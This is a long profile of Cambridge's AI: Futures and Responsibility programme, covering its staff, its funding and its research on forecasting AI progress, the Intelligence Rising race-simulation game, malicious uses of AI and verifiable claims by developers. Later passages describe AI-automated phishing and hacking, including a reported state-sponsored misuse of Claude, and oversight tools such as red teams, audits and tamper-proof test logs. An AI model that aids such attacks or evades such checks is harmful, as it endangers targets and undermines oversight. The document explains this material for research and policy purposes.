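# The AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme (AI:FAR) at the University of Cambridge

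## What the programme is, who runs it and who pays for it

The AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme (AI:FAR) is a research programme at the University of Cambridge. Its researchers study where artificial intelligence is heading, what catastrophic harm it might do, and how governments and companies could reduce the danger. Two Cambridge centres run it jointly, and it covers the research interests they share. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies threats to humanity's survival and other global catastrophes, whether from AI or other causes. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies only AI, but its topics range from consciousness and automated warfare to feminism and the natural environment. AI:FAR's director is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has a doctorate in genome evolution and has worked on the long-term effects of new technologies since 2011.

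AI:FAR lists three tasks on its website. "Understanding impacts" covers research on how AI might change society in extreme or long-lasting ways, partly through participatory exercises exploring a broad range of future scenarios. "Developing interventions" means looking for measures likely to do good across many possible futures, because the course of AI is uncertain. A rule that helps only if very powerful AI arrives within five years, or only if a single company builds it, would not meet this standard. "Implementing policies" means working with partners in academia, government, industry and civil society to get the recommendations acted on. This work commits academics to pressing for particular outcomes as well as analysing them, which is one reason to look closely at who they are and who funds them.

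A few terms recur in the programme's work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for the risk of very large harm across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies later rebuilt themselves. AI governance means the laws, standards, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Foresight is the structured study of possible futures through forecasts, scenarios, role play or expert elicitation (the systematic collection of specialists' judgments). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though exact definitions vary.

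The programme's page on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), *AI: Futures and responsibility*, groups its research under four headings: futures and foresight; governance, ethics and responsible innovation; safety, security and risk; and the global politics of AI. The global politics project also belongs to another CFI programme, AI: Narratives and Justice. The research has narrowed over the years. AI:FAR's *Research themes* lists older studies of AI in pandemic response, in defence and in critical systems such as global agriculture, and describes current work as "heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose systems and the organisations that develop them.

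### Origins

Ó hÉigeartaigh first worked on the subject at Oxford, where he managed the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology from 2011 to 2014, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He also set up the FHI-Amlin Collaboration on Systemic Risk. Through it, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied long-run threats to humanity, worked with the reinsurance industry on models of catastrophic risk.

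Ó hÉigeartaigh was already building CSER in Cambridge before his Oxford job ended. According to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy, he was CSER's founding executive director and worked with its founders to lead its establishment from 2013 to 2015. He then led its major research projects until 2020 and returned as acting director from 2021 to 2023.

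In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to develop the Strategic AI Research Centre, a collaboration between Cambridge and Oxford. In 2015/16 he helped to develop CFI, which also included Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. CFI opened in October 2016. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave it £10 million over ten years, according to *AI: what's the worst that could happen?*, The Long + Short's interview with Stephen Cave, the philosopher and former diplomat who was CFI's first executive director. From the start, CFI has brought together people from many fields, including machine learning, philosophy, history, literary studies, engineering and design, and most of them do not work on catastrophe.

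It is harder to establish when the two centres named their shared work AI:FAR, because the programme's website gives no founding date. The oldest passages in *Research themes* describe work from 2020, including a panel discussion on 17 June and an article then under review, and the file names of the images beside them are dated 20 November 2020. One passage calls Alexa Hagerty an "AI:FAR researcher". The name was therefore probably in use by the end of 2020. Papers that the same people wrote in earlier years came out of CSER or CFI, so calling them AI:FAR papers applies the name retroactively.

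The team spent a good part of that first recorded year on Covid-19. Asaf Tzachor, Jess Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote an article for *Nature Machine Intelligence* on the ethical and governance problems of scaling up AI quickly in a crisis. Cave, Whittlestone, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two colleagues prepared another, on the ethics of AI in pandemic management, for a special issue commissioned by the World Health Organization and the medical journal *BMJ*. Ó hÉigeartaigh also sat on the steering committee of a pandemic-response group at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The team was also writing about measuring AI progress and about ways for developers to back up their promises, and it continued to work on both subjects after the pandemic.

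### One team, two centres

Both parent centres, CSER and CFI, are now part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge founded in 2023. The institute also includes a third centre, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). When the institute launched, the university introduced Cave as its director. He now shares the post with Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing who also directs CHIA.

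In an undated job advertisement, *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*, CSER sought postdoctoral researchers to work in the AI:FAR team alongside researchers from its "sister centre" CFI. Applicants needed a doctorate in a field such as law, public policy, international relations, computer science or economics, or equivalent experience outside a university, and enough technical knowledge to follow computer scientists' discussions of AI. The recruits were to do their own research and build contacts in government, international organisations and industry. Because researchers employed by a centre can work for AI:FAR, a CSER or CFI address on a paper does not show whether the paper came out of the programme.

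Outside co-authors also make it harder to say which work should be credited to the programme. AI:FAR lists the 2020 report *Towards Trustworthy AI* among its work, but Haydn Belfield, Shahar Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on it with international colleagues, and several institutions backed it. The report is not Cambridge's alone, and the same is true of much of the work on AI:FAR's website. The people and institutions named on a title page are a safer guide to who produced the work.

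### The people

Ó hÉigeartaigh's main post has moved from CSER, which he once ran, to CFI. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff*, an undated list on a site with a 2026 copyright line, names him as associate director and programme director at CFI. He is a research affiliate at CSER, and the list names Sonja Amadae, a professor of international and global history, as CSER's director. According to CSaP, Ó hÉigeartaigh has advised the OECD, the United Nations and the British government, up to ministerial level in Britain, and co-chairs the international AI governance programme of the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

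In July 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced that he and his CFI colleagues Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo had joined the scientific panel for the European Union's AI Act. The panel's 60 independent experts serve for 24 months and advise the EU's AI Office and national authorities on applying the Act and assessing the risks of general-purpose models.

AI:FAR appears to have a single director. CFI's page for the programme gives Henry Shevlin and John Burden the title "Programme Co-Director", but this almost certainly refers to Kinds of Intelligence, another CFI programme. *Henry Shevlin CV* (Shevlin, 2026) lists the directorship of Kinds of Intelligence from April 2023 to June 2026 and no post at AI:FAR. CHIA's *John Burden* describes Burden as co-director of Kinds of Intelligence.

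Shevlin is a philosopher of cognitive science who works mainly on machine consciousness and people's relationships with AI. He came to Cambridge in 2017 and became a philosopher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2026. He remains associate director for education at CFI, a continuing role that the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity described as part-time in *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*. A senior member of one of AI:FAR's parent centres therefore works for a company whose products that centre's researchers study. This affects AI:FAR only indirectly, since Shevlin holds no office in the programme.

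Burden is an example of how people move between the centres. He is a computer scientist who works on how to evaluate the capability and generality of AI systems. He was a research associate at CSER by September 2020, when CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020) introduced him as a doctoral student about to finish at the University of York. He later became a senior research fellow at CFI, and CSER's *John Burden* now describes him as a former senior research associate. CHIA's profile still lists him on a CSER project, Solid Foundations, but that is probably out of date.

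The rest of the group includes current and former members. CFI's page lists 14 people under the programme without separating the two, and gives dates only for Whittlestone. Their roles, and what is known of their positions in 2026, are as follows.

| Person | Part in the programme's work | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | Co-author on AI safety research and on *Towards Trustworthy AI* | Assistant research professor at CSER in 2026 |
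| José Hernández-Orallo | Co-author on AI benchmarks and on the link between kinds of AI and safety problems | Senior research fellow at CFI; still on its staff in July 2026 |
| Jess Whittlestone | Co-author on AI in the pandemic and on warning signs of major AI progress | Senior research fellow at CFI from 2018 to 2021 |
| Haydn Belfield | Co-chair, with Kerry McInerney, of the Global Politics of AI project; co-author of *Towards Trustworthy AI* | Research fellow on CFI's undated page; absent from the institute's 2026 list |
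| Matthijs Maas | Associate fellow on the programme's page | Absent from the institute's 2026 list |
| Alexa Hagerty | Led the programme's discussions with people in industry in 2020 | Absent from CFI's page and from the institute's 2026 list |

Absence from the institute's list is weak evidence that someone has left. The list has 27 names and also omits Shevlin, Burden and Hernández-Orallo. Yet *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced*, from the university's School of Arts and Humanities, described Hernández-Orallo as a CFI staff member when he joined the EU panel. Belfield's position is the most uncertain. An undated member list in CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists him as academic project manager at CSER, which may be an earlier job or a second one.

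Hagerty's work on AI ethics differed in kind from the papers and policy reports that came to dominate, and would interest people with no view on human extinction. For six months in 2020 she ran small-group discussions, readings and short workshops with people from industry on the difficulties of responsible innovation. She also started a "citizen science" project, supported by the innovation charity Nesta, on how people see technologies that claim to recognise emotions. She was to write about inequality in the use of AI against Covid-19 with researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

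### The money

The Leverhulme grant is the largest sum for either centre that is easy to find in public records. CSaP confirms that it was £10 million, an average of £1 million a year over ten years. The grant was not AI:FAR's own and had to cover four universities and every programme that CFI runs. If the ten years began with the launch, they ended in October 2026. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project*, an undated page, still describes the centre as a Leverhulme Trust project and mentions no successor to the grant, so it is unclear how the CFI side of the programme is now funded.

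Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and co-found CSER, has given money specifically for AI:FAR. He distributes grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommended grant of $280,000 for the programme, payable to the University of Cambridge. Its stated purpose is general support, so the researchers can choose how to spend it.

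As a donor, Tallinn shares influence over the fund's grants with twelve outside recommenders. For every application, each recommender specifies a marginal utility function, which is in effect a curve of how much good they think each further dollar would do. Tallinn specifies similar curves for how far to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways to delegate the money, and the recommenders revise their curves as they argue with one another. In 2024 Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

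Six of the twelve sat on a Main Track and three each on a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track. The Fairness Track recommended $233,000 for AI:FAR, about a tenth of its total. The other $47,000 came from a "synthetic mean recommender", an equally weighted average of all twelve sets of curves. The Main Track and the Freedom Track recommended nothing for AI:FAR. The Main Track's omission is a little surprising, since it had by far the most money ($11.78 million) and backed many other organisations that work on catastrophic AI risk, as AI:FAR does. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received a recommendation of $1,083,000, nearly all of it from the Main Track.

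The $280,000 is a recommendation, and the fund warned that some grants might fall through if they proved too difficult or slow to arrange. It is roughly 1.5 per cent of the $19.01 million that the recommenders endorsed in the round. The table also shows a $20,000 "speculation grant", the fund's term for money it commits before a round is complete.

A year later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) named Ó hÉigeartaigh as one of six Main Track recommenders, who together recommended grants totalling $14.97 million of Tallinn's money. AI:FAR is not on the published list of recipients, so nothing there suggests that he steered funds to his own programme. But the ties are close, since Tallinn co-founded a parent centre, supported the programme by name, and then relied on its director's advice about whom else in the field to support. None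 of this shows that Tallinn shaped any finding, and a grant for general support gives a donor less influence over research than a contract for a particular study would. It does mean that the programme's work on catastrophic risk has had support from someone already convinced that the subject matters, and a reader who doubts that premise may fairly want the arguments to hold without assuming it.

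## How the programme tries to foresee and measure AI progress

Whether catastrophic AI risk deserves a research programme depends a good deal on how capable AI will become, and how fast. AI:FAR lists papers on this question under *Futures and foresight*, most with co-authors from outside Cambridge. They include a proposal for spotting early warnings of major advances, several attempts to measure what AI systems can do, and lessons from a role-playing game.

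### Warning signs

Around 2020, forecasts of advanced AI usually came from surveys that asked experts when it would arrive. In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper, Cremer and Whittlestone questioned how useful these surveys were, because the experts had no training in forecasting and disagreed widely, and because a date for human-level AI does not help a government know what to look out for in the meantime. Other projects tracked many measures of AI progress without working out which mattered most.

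In a paper, Carla Zoe Cremer, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone, then at CSER, proposed looking for "canaries", milestones that, when reached, are a warning that much larger advances may follow. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. According to AI:FAR, the paper won the best paper award at a workshop that Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-organised.

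The method starts from what AI cannot yet do. The paper draws on interviews with 25 experts, 14 in machine learning or AI-related computer science and the rest in fields such as philosophy, psychology, mathematics and animal cognition. Few people are qualified to list the steps to human-level AI, so the interviewers asked about the limits of deep learning (training many-layered networks on large amounts of data), which the experts knew better. Cremer and Whittlestone then turned each limit into a milestone, producing a list of more than thirty. If an expert said that networks could not reason about cause and effect, for instance, "causal reasoning" would become a milestone.

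The next step is to connect the milestones with arrows. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, without guaranteeing it. One arrow runs from forming abstract concepts to positing things that nobody can observe, and another runs from there to causal reasoning. A milestone with many outgoing arrows makes a good canary because a breakthrough there could speed up work on everything it points to. Governments would find such sudden, broad progress especially hard to manage.

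Cremer and Whittlestone developed the idea in a longer article, *Artificial Canaries* (2021), which Open Book Publishers reprinted in 2024. *Artificial Canaries* adds another kind of canary, the bottleneck, which is a single milestone that must be reached before an important one can be.

One of the 2020 canaries is "flexible memory", the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it in new settings. A system has to compress what it takes in before it can store it, so an arrow runs into flexible memory from abstract representations. Five arrows run out of it:

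- to reinterpreting old data, because the system must retrieve what it stored and change it;
- to learning from changing data, and to learning continually, because both mean updating old knowledge as new data comes in;
- to coping with "brittle" environments, where rewards come long after the actions that earned them, because the system has to remember what it did;
- to reasoning by analogy, because the system has to recall earlier observations to compare them with new ones.

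Whether AI has since acquired flexible memory depends on how strictly one reads the definition. On a loose reading AI has passed this canary, because AI agents can now write notes to a file, search them later and use them in a different task. It probably has not passed on a strict reading, because the notes sit outside the network, whose weights usually stay fixed after training, and a strict reader could say that the agent looks things up rather than learns.

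The downstream milestones are easier to judge. In late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires planning over long stretches with little feedback. They have also reached mathematical reasoning, which the authors placed downstream of their other 2020 canary, "symbol-like representations". This is awkward for the method, because the canaries should be easier to detect than the milestones they warn of. Finding out whether a network represents the world in discrete, separable parts takes specialist research and may not give a clear answer, whereas a finished task or a proof is easy to observe. A government that adopted these canaries in 2020 would have known which research to follow without knowing when to act.

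Researchers now tend to name warning signs that are easier to count. In 22 interview transcripts from *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants discuss what evidence would considerably change their views. Coding ability came up most often, eight times. One participant wanted to see 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, and several pointed to the length of task that AI can complete, which the nonprofit METR measures. Another suggested watching for AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive. These signs are much clearer than flexible memory, but some come late, since the change people wanted warning of is already under way by the time AI has made researchers ten times as productive.

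A narrower example in the 2021 article holds up better. Cremer and Whittlestone imagined asking people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. One plausible answer at the time was that voters stopped chatting once they realised they were talking to a bot. Progress in language processing would then be a warning, and regulators could monitor the technology or restrict access to it. The article came out 21 months before ChatGPT, so this warning would have been correct and left some time to act. Their suggested canary, sentiment analysis, was less apt. It is a single skill, whereas the bots improved because general-purpose language models got better at nearly everything together.

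Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, although the method calls for a mixed group of experts to debate it, and they described the result as an illustration. They suggested a low threshold for calling something a canary because they preferred false alarms to missed warnings. They also accepted that a canary helps only if some time passes between the milestone and its consequences, and that a good map of the route to advanced AI might help people build it sooner. They thought the benefits still outweighed these drawbacks, partly because an early warning would give citizens' panels something definite to discuss before companies had made the decisions.

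### Capability and generality

AI researchers mostly measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. At the same 2020 workshop, Ó hÉigeartaigh, José Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues presented a study of the research communities behind well-known benchmarks, such as the image-recognition test ImageNet. AI:FAR says the study examined how research and collaboration drive progress on these tests. The four published an article on the subject in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Studying these communities matters because scores can rise when more teams work on a test, as well as when someone has a better idea.

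An average score also hides where a system succeeds. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe et al., 2021) separates capability, which is how much a system can do, from generality, which is how fully it covers the tasks up to its own level of difficulty. People usually conflate the two. A simple assistant that handles every easy request is general but not very capable, while a chess program that can do nothing else is capable but not general. The research team, which included Ó hÉigeartaigh, worked at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, several Cambridge centres including CFI and CSER, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

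Their measure needs a difficulty value, h, for every task. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves. With each integral running over all difficulties from zero upwards:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh
- First moment: M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)
- Generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. The moment M is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. A system that solves every task up to difficulty Ψ and none beyond it has M = Ψ²/2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. Any other pattern of successes with the same capability has a larger spread.

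Suppose two systems attempt tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. One is steady and solves all the easy tasks, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The other is patchy and solves half of the tasks at every level, perhaps because it can do algebra but not geometry.

| | Steady system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at difficulty 0 to 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Solved at difficulty 4 to 6 | 50% | 50% |
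| Solved at difficulty 6 to 10 | 0% | 50% |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Capability, Ψ | 5 | 5 |
| First moment, M | 13 | 25 |
| Spread, S | √(26 − 25) = 1 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality, Γ | 1 | 0.2 |

The steady system is five times as general as the patchy one, though a leaderboard would rank them as equals. To compare tests with different difficulty scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised generality that runs from −1 to +1. It is 0 for a system whose success does not depend on difficulty, like the patchy one, and about 0.98 for the steady one. A negative value means the system does worse on easy tasks than on hard ones.

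The authors tried the measure on people, animals and machines. They gave 496 people 23 maze puzzles and found an average normalised generality of 0.31, with about 13 per cent scoring below zero. On letter-series puzzles, two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions scored well on capability but were less general than most of the 48 human participants. The programs solved some hard series but missed easy ones that followed another rule.

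Spearman's law of diminishing returns, an old hypothesis in psychology, holds that general intelligence is less pronounced in abler groups. If it applied to this measure, the most capable people should tend to be less general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rarely saw that. The correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for the humans on the letter series. The machines in these tests were small programs and image classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about today's general-purpose models.

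The results also depend on how difficulty is defined. In a comparison of 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, difficulty was first measured by how similar each flower was to flowers of other species. On that measure, a neural network ranked as the most capable program and a kind of decision tree as the most general. When difficulty was measured by how many conditions it took to classify a flower, two other programs ranked first. A general-purpose model faces all kinds of tasks, so there is no obvious single scale of difficulty for it.

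### Predicting where AI will succeed

A practical advantage of a general system is that people can predict fairly reliably whether it will manage a task if they know how hard the task is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lexin Zhou, Burden, Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, made such prediction a goal in its own right. The paper defines predictability as how well people can anticipate the important outcomes of using AI, such as its performance and safety. This can mean forecasting the whole field years ahead, but much of the paper concerns single tasks.

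The authors illustrate the idea with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same expected performance, 62.5 per cent. The first system's success depends on how winding the road is, and the second's on fog. Two others depend on both in a fairly simple way. The last two succeed and fail in patterns that are hard to capture. Knowing the 62.5 per cent figure would help a passenger about to cross the mountains in fog very little, but knowing the patterns for the first four cars would let the passenger decide sensibly whether to set off in one of them.

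In practice, this means building a second model that predicts, before the main system runs, whether it will do well on a particular task. A company could then refuse risky cases or send them to a different system. It is not enough to explain failures afterwards or to rely on the system's own confidence estimates.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* puts predictability ahead of performance, but does not treat it as enough on its own, since a car that always crashes is perfectly predictable. It calls for developers to look for the best trade-off between how well a system works and how well people can predict when it will work.

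The paper was mostly a call for research. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) supplied a working method. Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Burden and Hernández-Orallo list CFI as an affiliation, but other authors come from Microsoft Research Asia, the Educational Testing Service, Princeton and elsewhere. The project's online platform carries the name of CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme, so AI:FAR can claim only part of the credit.

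The method replaces the single difficulty value of 2021 with 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two record how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. A written rubric explains what each level from 0 to "5 or above" requires, with three examples per level. A puzzle that depends on somebody's false belief may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. Using a language model to apply the rubrics made it possible to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

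Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on the same scales. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. To make finer predictions, the researchers trained a separate program on the ratings. It predicted more accurately than programs that worked from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks unlike those it had trained on. Predictions are harder to make in those cases, and they matter to someone about to use AI for something new.

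The ratings also showed that many benchmarks do not measure what their designers say they do. Some have no questions at certain levels of the ability they are meant to test, and many also require other abilities. Larger model size mostly brought more knowledge, while training to reason step by step improved logic, mathematics and, to the authors' surprise, the understanding of other minds.

Other researchers have used the rubrics. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the 18 scales to choose smaller, cheaper sets of test questions, leaving out the two for unusualness and bundling. Zhou and colleagues designed the scales so that progress in AI would not exhaust them, and in principle they have no upper limit. But the written levels stop at "5 or above", and the 15 models tested date from early 2025 or before. Someone may already need to write levels 6 and 7 to tell today's best models apart.

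### Role play

None of these measures can show how governments and companies will react as AI improves. To explore this, AI:FAR has used a game called Intelligence Rising. Shahar Avin of CSER helped to create the game, which grew out of exercises he ran with researchers from Oxford in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. Ross Gruetzemacher, the lead author, works at Wichita State University and is affiliated with CSER.

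Four teams play the United States, China and two large technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its research effort on a chart of future AI technologies. It can keep either choice secret. All the teams commit before they learn what the others have done, and a facilitator then works out the results, often with dice. The chart ends in "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to determine whether it is safe, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for every team.

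The three facilitators each wrote down what they remembered and then sorted their notes together, with a fourth author leading the discussion. They settled on twelve recurring patterns. Spying and cyberattacks were widespread. Companies usually sided with their own governments. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Governments tended to react late. Agreements to slow down were rare, and teams often broke them in secret. The games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation.

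Some of these patterns reflect the game's rules more than they reflect the world. The designers set up the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless the governments acted early, which partly explains why governments were slow. The design also partly explains the broken agreements, since the facilitator asked each party in private whether it wished to cheat.

The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China behaved more consistently than the United States, but this finding reflects how such people imagine China. It is poor evidence about Beijing, which matters to anyone using the game in debates about an AI race.

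In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew the risks well and some worked on them. This result is harder to attribute to the rules or the players than the others, and it suggests that competitive pressure can overcome good intentions. But players near the end of a long game may simply want to see what happens, and a wrong decision in a game harms no one.

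Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit most of these problems. The facilitators had designed the game, earned fees for some sessions, and completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They also point out that the game gave the leading roles to giant companies when start-ups were producing the best systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, which still lead the field in late 2026, were not among the teams. In 2019 the designers made AI advance faster in the game than they really expected, to shake players' assumptions, and by 2024 they found that this pace had been closer to the truth than their own estimates.

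The case for the game is therefore stronger as training than as a forecast. Facilitators got the impression from talking to players that the game made them more willing to take drastic change seriously and less sure of their own plans. A separate study using surveys and interviews was still in progress in 2024. A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over the game that year. Since 2023, some sessions have used a "policy tree" that sets out ways to govern frontier AI. The findings about slow and unimaginative governments exclude those sessions, so they only describe players who did not have that help.

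## Its work on AI risks and on rules for developers

Players of Intelligence Rising face the danger that rivals will rush to build AI and lose control of it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) instead examined how criminals, terrorists and repressive governments might deliberately use AI to do harm, and how others could stop them. Four of the 26 authors worked at CSER: Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Simon Beard and Belfield. The lead author, Miles Brundage, was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and others came from organisations such as OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, when the name AI:FAR was probably not yet in use.

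### Deliberate misuse

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers. They sorted attacks by what the attacker threatens, and illustrated each kind with short fictional scenarios:

- Digital security concerns computer systems. In one scenario, a woman who manages a security robot opens a brochure for model trains. An AI system picked the bait from her online profile, and malware in the brochure steals her password.
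- Physical security concerns people and infrastructure. An assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the make that a ministry uses. The robot joins the others at work and explodes near the finance minister.
- Political security concerns a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully and make legitimate decisions. Police come for a man because software has flagged his angry posts and his purchase of smoke bombs.

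"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change what a typical attack looks like. Its main example of an expanded threat is phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving away money or information. An attacker can send one crude message to millions of people, or study a single victim and write something convincing, which takes skilled labour. If software did the research and writing, attackers could send convincing messages to millions of people. More people would be able to attempt such attacks, and more victims would be worth targeting.

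New threats arise where AI can do what no person could, such as steering every drone in a large swarm. They also arise from weaknesses in AI systems. For example, a few altered pixels can make a driverless car's software misread a stop sign. The authors thought the typical attack would become more effective, more closely targeted and harder to trace. They also suspected that attackers who never see their victims would be less reluctant to harm them.

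Their four main recommendations were mild: policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, the field should borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and more kinds of people should join the discussion. Their questions about openness were more controversial, because AI researchers at the time published much of their work freely. They asked whether some results should go through a risk assessment before publication, and whether companies should let customers use a powerful model on the company's servers without handing over the model itself. Most leading Western developers now sell access to their best models this way.

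Two of the forecasts can be checked against later events, although both events came after the five years the authors were considering. The first forecast was that attackers would automate hacking. In 2018 the authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The authors were therefore right that software would take over skilled labour in hacking. They also expected attacks to be harder to trace, which fits this case less well. Anthropic had records of how the attackers used its model, so it could investigate them and close their accounts. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave no such records with a developer.

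The other forecast was that people would make realistic videos of politicians doing or saying things that never happened. Trinity College Dublin's *Generative AI poses major threat to democracy* describes a fake video of this kind, which showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's October 2025 presidential election. Connolly still won. The authors had also called online platforms critical points of control. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the video, but only after it had received tens of thousands of views on the site.

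### Claims that outsiders can check

Developers often respond to such dangers by promising to be careful, and by 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which AI:FAR's website calls *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued that the public needed something firmer than promises, and proposed ways of checking developers. The report has 59 authors from 30 institutions. Two of the five lead authors, Avin and Belfield, were at Cambridge, and two others worked at OpenAI, a leading developer.

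A principle such as "our AI will be safe" does not specify what a company must do in a particular case. Outsiders cannot see whether the company has kept to it, and the company faces no consequences if it has not. A careless company can therefore easily publish the same principle as a careful one. The careful company cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners on safety, and may feel that it has to do the same.

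The paper's alternative is the verifiable claim, a falsifiable statement that people can test against evidence and arguments, even if the evidence falls short of proof. It gives the example of airline passengers, who trust aircraft because of the laws, technology and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than because of manufacturers' publicity.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposes several institutional mechanisms. An outside auditor could see a developer's secrets under secure conditions and report whether its claims are true. One suggestion for paying for this is a "regulatory market", in which the government sets the required level of safety and private organisations compete to design the detailed oversight. The paper also proposes red team exercises, in which people attack a system as an enemy would, and bounties for outsiders who report flaws. Developers could also share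 information about incidents, but a company that admits a failure embarrasses itself mainly for the benefit of others. The paper therefore suggests that a neutral third party collect the incident reports and remove the names.

The software mechanisms include audit trails, which are logs of how people built, tested and used a system, and interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs. The authors warn that a clear but inaccurate explanation of a model's outputs could make people trust a system too much.

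They also want developers to use methods that protect personal data. One is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person. In a survey that asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, for example, each person could flip a coin and answer truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second flip decides the answer. If p is the true share of people whose answer is yes, the expected share of recorded yeses is p/2 + 1/4. A result of 40 per cent therefore suggests a true share of about 30 per cent, but a single yes reveals little about the person who gave it.

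A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer's hardware that protects data and programs even from someone who has broken into the rest of the machine. A related technique, remote attestation, lets a computer give an outsider cryptographic proof of which software it is running. In one test cited in the paper, each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside it, and the model's final accuracy was 90.8 per cent instead of 92.4. Careful accounting of computing power would also help, because an auditor who found that a company had much more of it than its reported projects used could ask what the rest was for. The paper also recommends that governments buy computing power for academics, who otherwise cannot repeat the largest experiments.

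Suppose a developer states that it tested a new model for help with making biological weapons and found no serious danger. An outsider who wanted to check this would need quite a lot:

| Question | Evidence that would help | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What does "no serious danger" mean? | A written threshold, set before the tests | The threshold may be too generous |
| Is the model on sale the one the developer tested? | A cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model, and attestation that the same one is running | The developer may have changed the safeguards or tools around it |
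| Did the developer report every result? | A tamper-proof log of all test runs | Staff may have run other tests elsewhere |
| Were the tests hard enough? | Access for an independent red team that includes biologists, with safeguards on and off | A determined attacker may have more time |
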